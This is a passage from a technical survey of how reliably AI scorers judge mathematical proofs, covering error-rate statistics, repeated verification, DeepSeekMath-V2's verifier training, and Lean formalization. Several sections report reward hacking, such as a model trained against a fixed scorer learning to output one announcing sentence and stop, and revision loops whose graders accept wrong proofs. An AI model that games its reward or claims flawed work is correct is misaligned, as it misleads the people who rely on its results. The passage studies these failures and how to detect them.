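Suppose the scorer accepts none of n incorrect proofs. Its false acceptance rate could still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no acceptance is (1 − F)^n if the proofs are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of F at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a scorer rejects all 300 incorrect proofs in a test, the rule of three lets us conclude only that F is below about 1%. If π = 0.02 and T = 0.9, an F of 1% gives a precision of 65%, so about a third of the proofs the scorer accepts could still be incorrect.

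Showing that F is low enough for 99% precision would require about 770 incorrect proofs, none of them accepted, if π = 0.3, and about 16,000 if π = 0.02. Even the smaller samples take a lot of expert time. A proof in Hard2Verify took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 minutes to review. At that pace, getting 300 incorrect proofs from a source with π = 0.3 would require labelling about 430 proofs, which would take roughly 1,100 hours.

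Experts can check precision alone with less work by reading only accepted proofs. If 300 randomly chosen accepted proofs all turn out to be correct, the rule of three gives a lower bound of about 99% on the precision, whatever π is. With π = 0.02, the scorer would need to process over 16,000 submissions to accept that many, but nobody has to read the rest. The result holds only for that mix of proofs. It also gives no estimate of T, so the scorer might be rejecting most of the correct proofs without anyone noticing.

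Both calculations assume that the proofs are independent. The proofs in IMO-GradingBench come from only 30 problems, and a scorer that misses a tempting mistake in one proof will probably miss the same mistake in others. A thousand such proofs therefore provide less information about F than a thousand proofs of different theorems would.

Labelling mistakes also limit how low an F a sample can measure. If 2% of the proofs labelled incorrect are really correct, a perfect scorer will appear to have F = 2%. Measuring an F below 1% therefore requires labels more reliable than experts usually manage alone. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, cite agreement of about 90% between competition judges who only pass or fail a solution. Having a second expert grade each proof, and a third settle disagreements, should reduce labelling mistakes, at two or three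 times the cost.

### How current models do on graded proofs

Hard2Verify contains 200 proofs and solutions that three models wrote for 80 recent olympiad problems, most of them open-ended. The annotators marked a step incorrect if it contained a mistake, left out a case, cited a theorem whose conditions weren't met, or relied on an earlier incorrect step. A response counts as correct only if all of its steps are correct.

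The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 responses were correct and 158 were incorrect. GPT-5, the best of the 29 models that Pandit and colleagues tested, accepted 36 of the correct responses and 10 of the incorrect ones, so T was about 86% and F about 6%. Because the samples are small, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 72% to 93% for T and 3% to 11% for F. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 of the correct responses but also 126 of the incorrect ones. Weaker models generally had a high T but were poor at rejecting incorrect responses.

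Rejecting a wrong proof is easier than locating its first error. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the incorrect responses, but its step labels correctly located the first error in only about 68% of them. In the other rejections, it either missed the first error and objected to a later step, or objected to a step that the annotators had accepted. The location of its objection is therefore not a reliable guide for repairing a proof.

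Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer commercial models on the same responses. The models' balanced accuracy ranged from 81.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 86.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, compared with 89.7% for GPT-5 in the earlier test. The two teams used different prompts, and each misjudged correct response lowers balanced accuracy by 1.2 points, so three such errors are enough to account for the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The lower scores therefore don't show that the newer models are worse.

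IMO-GradingBench uses a different standard. Human graders gave about 1,000 proofs in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad a mark out of 7, and the studies described here count a proof as correct only if it got all 7 points. A scorer that accepts a proof that lost one point therefore makes a false acceptance. The same four commercial models reached balanced accuracies of 80.7% to 85.4%.

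Balanced accuracy doesn't determine precision, because it fixes only the difference between the two rates, T − F, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For Claude Fable 5.1, at 85.4%, the difference is about 0.71. If T were 0.95, F would be 0.24, and the precision at a base rate of 30% would be 63%. If T were 0.75, F would be 0.04, and the precision at the same base rate would be 88%. Anyone choosing a scorer for acceptance decisions needs both rates, but many published tables give only balanced accuracy.

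*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers university mathematics instead of olympiad problems. Five models wrote proofs for 272 problems in ten subjects, from analysis to graph theory, and 48 experts graded the proofs from 0 to 1. A proof passes with a score of at least 0.9, which allows for an oversight such as leaving out a small edge case or not fully explaining a fact. A proof with one isolated mathematical mistake gets 0.75 and fails. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

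Seven models then graded the same proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate, 72.2%, was closest to the experts', but it failed 12.3% of the good proofs and passed 39.6% of the bad ones. These errors partly cancel in the overall rate, which makes the agreement look better than it is.

For GPT-5.2 Pro, the overall pass rate of 74.1% implies T ≈ 0.91. Its precision on these proofs was therefore about 83%, mostly because two-thirds of them were correct. If 30% had been correct, the same error rates would have given a precision of 51%.

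The errors also varied by subject. Most of the models scored proofs too high in combinatorics, where Llama 4 Maverick's scores averaged 0.36 above the experts'. Some scored them too low in complex analysis, apparently because they penalised routine steps that an expert would accept. A single F for all of mathematics can therefore be badly wrong for a particular subject.

The study may understate how well models can grade proofs, for two reasons. Gonzalez and colleagues asked for the score before the reasons, so a model without internal reasoning had to grade before it had worked through the proof. They also tested models that were current in early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. But a more detailed rubric with stricter, course-specific instructions didn't help GPT-5.2 Pro, and the correlation between its scores and the experts' went from 0.69 to 0.67.

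Ospanov and colleagues planted mistakes in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, rather than collecting existing errors. They chose each mistake, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, to match a deduction in the marking scheme. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. An error here is anything that loses points under the scheme, so imprecise notation can count.

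Two experts graded the solutions independently. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.76. None of the 20 models in the study agreed with the expert grades that closely.

This recent study covers only 48 solutions to six problems, and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make. Agreement on a seven-point scale also does not give an acceptance rate. A model that gives a 7 to every proof worth 6 would have a high kappa but accept many flawed proofs.

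### Rejecting a proof on a single objection

Since most scorers err towards acceptance, one remedy is to run the scorer k times and accept the proof only if every run accepts it. Huang, Tang and colleagues call this pessimistic verification (*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, 2026).

The benefit of requiring all k runs to accept a proof depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose k = 8 and a single run accepts incorrect proofs at a rate of F = 0.2. If the runs err independently, all eight accept an incorrect proof with probability 0.2⁸, or about 0.000003. If they always err together, F is still 0.2. Each extra run may also reject a correct proof. If these false rejections are independent, T, the rate at which correct proofs are accepted, falls from 0.95 to 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. In the worst case, F stays at 0.2 while T falls to 0.66. If 30% of the proofs are correct,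 precision then drops from 67% with one run to 59% with eight.

Real scorers fall between these extremes. Let q_i be the probability that a single run accepts incorrect proof i. Repeated runs of one model on one proof are separate random draws, so all k accept it with probability q_i^k, and the false acceptance rate of the whole rule is the average over the incorrect proofs:

$$F_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} q_i^{\,k},$$

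where M is the number of incorrect proofs. As k grows, this average approaches the share of proofs with q_i = 1, whose errors the scorer never sees. If a scorer always misses the error in 15% of incorrect proofs and misses it in 6% of runs on the rest, then F is 0.20 with one run and 0.15 with eight. More runs after that achieve nothing except more false rejections. For this reason, F_k should come from running the full rule on labelled proofs and counting, not from raising a single-run rate to the power k.

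The same reasoning explains why majority voting helps so little. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of detecting a particular error. With nine runs, there is a 96% chance that at least one detects it, but only a 10% chance that a majority do. Majority voting barely changed the results in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Pandit and colleagues also found no real gain from voting over up to 16 short runs of gpt-oss-20B, an open model. Letting the same model reason longer in one run, however, raised the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect steps from 60% to 71%.

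The best version of pessimistic verification in the experiments checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a check reports an error. Obvious errors can be caught in one check, and later checks focus on a few lines at a time. On IMO-GradingBench, with at most seven checks per proof, GPT-5-mini's T fell from 0.92 to 0.85, and its F fell from about 0.34 to 0.18. At a base rate of 30%, that raises the precision from about 54% to 66%. If the seven checks had missed errors independently, F would have fallen to about 0.0005, so GPT-5-mini must miss many of the same errors repeatedly, even when it focuses on the lines that contain them.

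Part of the fall in T may come from errors in the labels. Huang and colleagues read proofs that the graders had given full marks but the method had rejected. Of 20 such rejections by GPT-5, they judged that 9 pointed to a critical error the graders had missed, 9 to a minor flaw, and 2 to no real problem. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model, they judged 18 of 20 objections to be nonsense. The researchers were assessing their own method, so an independent review would be useful.

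Correcting labels this way can also bias the results in the scorer's favor. If reviewers reread only the proofs that the graders marked "correct" and the scorer rejected, any label they change to "incorrect" improves the scorer's figures. Errors that both the graders and the scorer missed still count as correct acceptances. A fair review would also include a random sample of the proofs on which the graders and the scorer agreed.

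Because they distrusted the labels, the researchers also tested the method on solving problems. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote proofs for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them until the checks found nothing wrong. Out of 42 points, it got 13 without any checking, 17 with twelve repeated checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that divides the proof. This was one attempt at six problems, graded by the researchers, and the score on one problem went down with checking. Even the highest-scoring set of revised proofs lost 20 points, so a proof can pass every check and be wrong.

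### Errors that scorers share

Using different models for the runs should help more than repeating one if they overlook different errors, but they often overlook the same ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the combined verdict of nine leading models used as judges is worth about as much as that of two judges who err independently. In *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, Miranda (2026) gives the possibility that judges err together as a reason to leave proof checking to Lean.

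Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol to label every step of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. Each model got at least one label wrong in 20% to 28% of the proofs. If these failures were independent, we would expect all four models to fail together on fewer than one of the 200 proofs, but they did so on 26.

However, a model fails on a proof here if it doesn't match every step label, so it can fail on an incorrect proof without accepting it. One of the 26 proofs concerns the theorem that any 1,985 distinct numbers with no prime factor above 25 include four whose product is a perfect fourth power. The proof pairs up numbers whose product is a square, and the label puts the error at step 5, which gives the number of pairs. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected it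 but first objected at step 6.

The label is doubtful in this case. According to the paper, step 5 doesn't justify its count, but the induction in that step works, because whenever more than 512 numbers remain, two of them form a suitable pair, and removing them leaves a smaller case. The gap is in step 6, which identifies each pair by the square root of its product. Different pairs can have the same product, as 2 × 18 and 4 × 9 do, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The two models that flagged step 6 seem to have been right about the prose proof. The Lean line for step 5 already identifies the pairs by their roots, which may be why the formal proof failed one step earlier.

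Another of the 26 is a real shared error. The proof, discussed in the previous section, introduces S as a name for a sum and then stops without proving the theorem, but all four models accepted all nineteen steps.

The paper shows only these two of the 26 proofs, so readers can't tell how many of the others are like the first. The labels come from the same pipeline as the training data, where an audit judged many of the steps flagged as mathematical errors to be sound. When four strong models all disagree with such a label, the label may well be wrong, so the 26 proofs probably overstate how often the models make the same mistake. But even if only a quarter of them are real shared errors, that is still about ten times as many as independent failures would produce.

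A scorer trained differently can make different errors. A small verifier that had a longer training run, ending on LeanPRM, matched every label on 8 of the 26 proofs, partly because it had learned the labelling conventions, including the one for unfinished proofs. It also failed on 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled perfectly. In one of these, the small verifier accepted a proof containing an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which all four commercial models flagged. Adding such a verifier to a group of prompted models could catch errors that more runs of the same models would keep missing. It would also add false rejections, so T and F need to be measured again for the expanded group on labelled proofs.

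## Selecting and training proofs by their scores

A false acceptance rate F is an average over the incorrect proofs in a test sample, so it applies to new proofs only if they contain a similar mix of errors. Two common uses of a scorer, search and reinforcement learning, change that mix. Search generates many proofs and keeps one that the scorer accepts, while reinforcement learning trains a model to write proofs that score well. Both favour correct proofs, but also incorrect proofs whose errors the scorer misses.

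### Searching until a proof passes

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 1,000, and a scorer has T = 0.9 and F = 0.01. That F is lower than any measured rate in the previous section. Out of 1,000 attempts, the scorer accepts on average 0.9 correct proofs and about 10 incorrect ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.001\times 0.9}{0.001\times 0.9 + 0.999\times 0.01}\approx 0.08.$$

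A search that stops at the first accepted proof would take about 92 attempts on average and would end with an incorrect proof eleven times out of twelve. Raising the precision to 99% would require an F of about 1 in 110,000.

The situation is worse for a problem that the model can't solve at all. The scorer accepts only one incorrect proof in a hundred, but if its errors on different attempts are independent, the chance that it rejects all 1,000 incorrect proofs is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. The search would therefore return an incorrect proof for nearly every such problem.

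Best-of-N selection, which keeps the proof with the highest score, is also unreliable when correct proofs are rare. If only one of 1,000 attempts is correct, and it outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one 99% of the time, about ten incorrect attempts will still score higher on average.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured the effect on programming problems, where unit tests show which programs work. Model judges scored 1,920 candidate programs without seeing a reference solution, and the highest-scoring program out of every 16 was selected. The judges overrated the selected programs much as they had overrated programs from a model trained against them, so selection alone could inflate the scores. Having a judge write its own solution before scoring reduced the overrating only for judges that could solve the task, and it made the smallest judge worse.

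### Two ways for the reward to rise

Reinforcement learning makes proofs with above-average rewards more likely. If an accepted proof earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the expected reward is

$$\pi T + (1-\pi)F,$$

where π is the share of correct proofs. The reward can rise because π rises, which is the purpose of the training, or because F does. These invented figures show that the two can look identical from the reward alone:

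| | π | T | F | Expected reward | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 79% |
| More proofs are correct | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 93% |
| More errors get past the scorer | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 47% |

F can rise without any change to the scorer. Suppose 99% of a model's incorrect proofs contain an error that the scorer always catches, and 1% contain an error that it never catches. Then F is 1%. Only the second kind earns a reward, so training makes it more common. If it completely replaces the first kind, F rises to 100%.

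### DeepSeekMath-V2

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write proofs in prose, with a learned verifier supplying the reward. The verifier gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a generally sound proof with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap. A proof that cites a published result must also prove that result.

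To train the verifier, the researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts graded a random sample. The verifier reads a proof, describes the flaws it finds and gives a grade s′. If its answer has the required format, it receives a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's grade.

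With this reward, the verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right grade for invented reasons. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's written analyses and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. They then trained the verifier further, multiplying its reward by the meta-verifier's rating, which is also from 0 to 1. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the grades stayed the same.

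The ratings came from the same meta-verifier that had supplied part of the reward, so they may have risen partly because the analyses had become better at getting high ratings from it. Meta-verification also addresses invented flaws more directly than missed ones. The accuracy of the grades did not change, so there is no sign that meta-verification lowered F.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a later system that uses a similar method. Its verifier's reward depends on how well the verifier's analysis agrees with an expert's. The system runs the verifier eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. It outperformed GPT-5.5 on held-out proofs.

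DeepSeek's researchers next trained a generator to write proofs. They had noticed that when it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. So they rewarded its self-assessment too. Let s now be the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the generator's own grade, and m the meta-verification rating of its self-assessment. For a response in the right format, the reward is

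$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

With m = 1, the extreme cases are:

| Verifier's grade | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

The reward formula favors agreement with the verifier, so it rewards honesty only when the verifier is right. When the verifier correctly rejects a proof, the generator gets a higher reward for reporting the failure than for claiming success. But when the verifier wrongly gives a flawed proof a 1, the generator gets 1.00 for calling the proof correct and only 0.76 for calling it worthless.

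As the generator improved, its errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new training examples. The researchers automated the labelling in three steps:

1. The verifier analyses each proof n times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, m meta-verifications check it, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them agree.
3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest grade that the proof received, that grade becomes its label. If no reported flaw survives the checks, the label is 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

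Repeated analyses can catch an error that a single one usually misses, and training on the resulting label can teach the next verifier to find such errors more often. But if every analysis misses the error, the proof gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept it. In the last two rounds of training, the automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks found good agreement with experts, but they don't give a rate.

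DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas on 91 in-house problems, but DeepSeek's final verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2 was the only one of the three models trained to score well with a verifier of this kind. The same verifier graded an experiment on the 31 shortlisted problems for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which scores rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times.

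The competition results are stronger evidence, because mathematical experts graded the proofs. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then repeatedly revised the best ones in response to the reported flaws, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. The experts read the highest-scoring proof for each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
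|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with a best human score of 90. All 20 fully solved problems had proofs that passed every check, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. So training against a learned scorer can produce a very strong prover, at least when the developers keep improving the scorer and can check proofs extensively.

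The results are weaker evidence of how far to trust a proof that passes all 64 checks. Even if 20 proofs passed and all of them were correct, that would only establish, with 95% confidence, that the precision is above about 86%. The researchers also don't report how F changed as the generator improved.

### A reward that rose without better mathematics

DeepSeek retrained its verifier as the generator improved. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the scorer stays fixed. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a process reward model's scores as the only reward. AIME answers are numbers, so the researchers could compare the reward with the share of correct answers.

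With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B as the scorer, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above 4%. To find out what the reward was paying for, the researchers had solutions to the 2025 problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The untrained model's solutions had an average score of 0.246 and the trained model's 0.641, but the rephrased versions of the latter scored only 0.472. The share of the gain that vanished was

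$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

The other 57% shouldn't count as better reasoning either. It remained when the wording changed, but the low accuracy during training suggests that much of it came from wrong solutions whose content happened to score well.

Tests on ordinary solutions gave little sign that training against these scorers would fail. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions that nobody had optimized for the scorer, the average score changed by only 0.02 for the larger (7B) Skywork model and 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A direct search for text that raises scores also had little success against the Qwen scorer, yet training against it failed even faster. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the model being trained had learned to write one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop.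 That sentence received a high reward because it contained no wrong step for the scorer to detect.

The small model could solve almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce and nearly all the available reward came from incorrect ones. A stronger model might have improved, but any model faces the same conditions on hard theorems, where π is low. Model judges can also accept text that proves nothing if a person or a training process has shaped it to influence them.

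### Loops that settle on a wrong proof

A system can adapt to its scorer without training. Many systems for olympiad problems pair a solver with a grader, often the same model with different instructions. The solver revises its proof until the grader reports no more flaws. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure of these loops: revision removes the visible flaws but leaves a wrong proof that both solver and grader rate as basically correct.

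Their main example is a system that Yichen Huang and Lin Yang published in 2025. In an evaluation by Luong and colleagues, the system produced solutions to 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, and its own grader gave each solution full marks in five separate calls. The benchmark's grader, which had reference solutions, marked most of them completely wrong. Dang and colleagues trace the failures to a loophole in the instructions for the system's own grader. They could run only limited tests of the system, and they found a single false acceptance in the one run they analysed. That solution passed five checks in a row even though it stated that its last step was missing.

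To escape such loops, their own system extracts the unproved claims on which a stalled proof depends. It gives each claim to a fresh copy of the solver, without the surrounding proof, and gives the claim's negation to another copy. Isolating a claim can expose an error that is easy to overlook inside the proof. For example, the flawed odd-numbers proof from the first section depends on the claim that any two odd integers equal 2k + 1 for the same k, which is obviously false when stated alone, since 3 and 5 are a counterexample. If the grader accepts a proof of either the claim or its negation but not both, the system adds the result to a shared memory for the next round of solvers. One solver in each round starts without that memory, so that the system doesn't commit too early to one idea.

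With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on the same 30 problems. Without the extraction stage it scored 34.3%, even with a budget of about 2.1 million tokens per problem. An automatic grader with reference solutions produced both scores. In a separate test on one of the problems, both versions had the same token budget. Without extraction, the internal grader gave 6 out of 7 to a completely incorrect solution, and the system stopped improving. The comparison removes the whole extraction stage, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the fresh context and how much from having extra lemmas to build on.

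The researchers also tested versions of their grader on 1,000 model-written solutions that humans had graded, counting a score of at least 6 out of 7 as acceptance. The strict version had T ≈ 74% and F ≈ 17%. A version that could also use three of the system's other attempts had T ≈ 91% and F ≈ 27%, and it matched the human grades much more often. But the strict version worked better in the full system, where a false rejection leads to another round of work and a false acceptance can end the search with a wrong proof.

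### How much error training tolerates

If T and F stay constant during training, the expected reward can be rewritten as

$$\pi T+(1-\pi)F = F+(T-F)\,\pi.$$

The first term is the same for every proof, so it drops out when training compares each proof with the average for its theorem. This leaves the difference J = T − F. In the mathematical analysis of *Rate or Fate?* (2026), errors mainly slow learning as long as J is positive. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor incorrect answers, and when J is negative, incorrect answers take over. J is positive whenever balanced accuracy is above 50%. The verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K has T ≈ 0.89 and F ≈ 0.75, so J ≈ 0.14. It would therefore still be usable as a reward, but with about a seventh of the signal of a perfect verifier.

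Experiments support this only for random errors. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of problems with final answers, still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, while clean rewards brought it to 75.9%. Some of this gain may not have come from the reward, because a related Qwen model gained 21 points on the same benchmark when trained with completely random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

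A scorer tends to miss the same kinds of mistake repeatedly, so its errors on proofs are unlikely to be random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such systematic errors on arithmetic tasks, using checkers that wrongly accepted any answer with a particular feature. Accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6% with one feature, and stalled at 64.3% with another. A feature that earned a false acceptance only half the time did little harm. Gupta and Joshi explain that the damage depends on how much extra reward the feature brings and how often the model already produces it. The initial F measures neither, so a J close to 1 at the start of training doesn't rule out a collapse.

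But systematic errors don't always grow. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small models to write code for 250 programming tasks. One group of runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which accept some wrong programs, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per task instead. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow over 400 steps.

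The untrained models already produced the same wrong programs, and Zhang found no sign that training taught the models new ways to pass. Before training, he sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted fairly well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

Zhang's experiment used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and fixed tests. Prose proofs offer many more ways to hide a gap, and a learned scorer responds to wording as well as logic. The theory and experiments on tolerance cover only code, arithmetic and problems with final answers, so nobody yet knows how large F can safely be when training on proofs.

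### What audits can correct

A rising reward together with falling correctness requires a specific balance. Let A be the share of proofs that the scorer accepts and P the precision of acceptance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, assume that the scorer accepts every correct response, so the share of correct responses is AP. As training proceeds, it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(AP)}{dt}=P\,\frac{dA}{dt}+A\,\frac{dP}{dt}.$$

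The first term is the gain from more acceptances and the second is the loss from lower precision. If A rises from 50% to 60% while P falls from 80% to 60%, the reward goes up but the share of correct responses falls from 40% to 36%.

Their analysis identifies two causes of falling precision. First, each training update reinforces accepted errors in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. Second, a change that makes correct responses more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of accepted errors even more. For example, learning to write in the style of a careful proof may increase the number of flawed proofs that are accepted by more than it increases the number of correct proofs.

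Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record alone is not enough to determine whether accepted responses are correct. Their proof compares two worlds with the same scorer and the same model. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The responses, scores and training updates have the same distribution in both, so no alarm based only on these records can distinguish the two worlds. Collecting more scores from the same scorer doesn't help. The proof doesn't rule out detection by someone who reads the responses and knows mathematics, because the record doesn't contain that knowledge.

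The researchers then add audits to determine whether an accepted response is correct. They use the audited errors to compute a change to the model that would make such errors less likely, and remove the part of that change that would alter how fast total acceptance grows. If accepted errors become rarer while total acceptance grows at the same rate, more correct responses must be accepted than otherwise would be.

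They tested this on a toy task in which a small model replaces digits according to rules and a faulty checker looks only at the last two. After ordinary training, 99.4% of the model's answers were accepted but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. Partial auditing works this well only when the errors are alike, so that auditing one copied answer helps identify the others. Errors in proofs are more varied, and expert labels are sometimes wrong.

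When only some responses can be audited, the choice of which to audit matters. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) found that, on coding problems, starting with those where few attempts passed suppressed wrong solutions with half as many audits. A false acceptance has the most influence on these hard problems because training compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If one of eight attempts passes, its reward is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 above the average, whereas if seven pass, each reward is only 0.125 above it.

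The size of the penalty for a discovered error also matters. If all the accepted attempts on a problem are wrong, changing their rewards from 1 to 0 gives every attempt the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Changing them to −1 instead pushes the model away from those errors.

Occasional checks may not be enough against a strong systematic error. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step meant that learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse required the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the feature that the faulty checker rewarded. Expert grading of proofs would be far too slow to use that often.

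### Measuring again during training

Developers can check whether the scorer still works by holding back a second one, preferably trained differently, and using it only for measurement. If the reward keeps rising while the second scorer's acceptance rate stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting the first scorer. The second scorer is no longer independent once developers use it to select proofs, choose between versions of the model or adjust the reward. It may also miss the same errors as the first, so it can't replace expert readers entirely.

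For the expert sample, suppose that partway through training the model writes 1,000 proofs of theorems it hasn't trained on, and the scorer accepts 600 of them. Experts read 60 randomly chosen proofs from each side of the decision. They find 9 incorrect proofs among those the scorer accepted and 45 among those it rejected. Scaled up, that makes 90 incorrect proofs among the 600 accepted and 300 among the 400 rejected, so

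$$F\approx\frac{90}{90+300}\approx 23\%, \qquad T\approx\frac{510}{510+100}\approx 84\%.$$

If F was 10% before training, it has more than doubled. The estimate is rough, since 9 out of 60 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 8% to 26%, but it is good enough to catch a failure like the ones above. The sample has to be random because audits aimed at the most suspicious proofs distort the estimate of F, although they are better for correcting the training.

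*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes an audit of this kind in mathematics, though the checkers were programs, not learned scorers. A model proposed counterexamples, and one of the researchers judged 177 of them without relying on the programs' decisions. Of the 101 that the programs had accepted, 2 were invalid. The paper calls this 2.0% the false-accept rate, but F is the share of invalid answers that were accepted, which was 2 of 76, or 2.6%.

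Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and the end of training. Measurements in between would show when the scorer began to fail, so developers could return to an earlier version of the model. After training, developers also have to choose the acceptance threshold again, using proofs by the finished model.

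## Translating a proof into Lean and reading the result

A scorer's error rates can change whenever the source of the proofs changes, so its users have to keep measuring them. Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. The difficulty is getting from the prose to a formal text with the same meaning. A careful check has seven steps:

1. Write the theorem's statement in Lean.
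2. Have people who know both Lean and the subject review the statement.
3. Write the proof in Lean.
4. Compile it.
5. Confirm that it has no gaps and no added axioms.
6. Run it through independent checkers.
7. If someone must vouch for the prose itself, compare the formal argument with it.

Using a model for steps 1 and 3 is called autoformalization. Ordinary programs carry out steps 4 to 6. Steps 2 and 7 depend on someone's judgement of what the mathematics means, and most of the problems described below arise in these two steps.

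### Getting the statement right

The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, not the prose theorem, so no later mechanical check will catch a mistake in the formal statement. Such mistakes can be hard to notice, because a Lean function has to return a value for every input, even where the mathematics defines none. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Let n be the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers, and let r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x = n, y = 0 is always a solution, so r is undefined.

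But a translator can define n with Mathlib's `sInf`, which returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. Then n is 0 and r is 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Mathlib's `Nat.find` would have required the translator to prove that n exists.

Reviewers can look for such errors by unfolding each definition, trying it on small cases, and proving facts that should hold if the definition is right. It also helps to settle the statement before anyone has a proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, recommends "challenge files", which state a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. A prover that has to match the file can't substitute an easier theorem, although the file may contain a mistake. Timothy Chow replied in the same discussion that this is far more practical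 for a famous conjecture than for a lemma in a preprint. The average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version of such a lemma means the same as the prose version.

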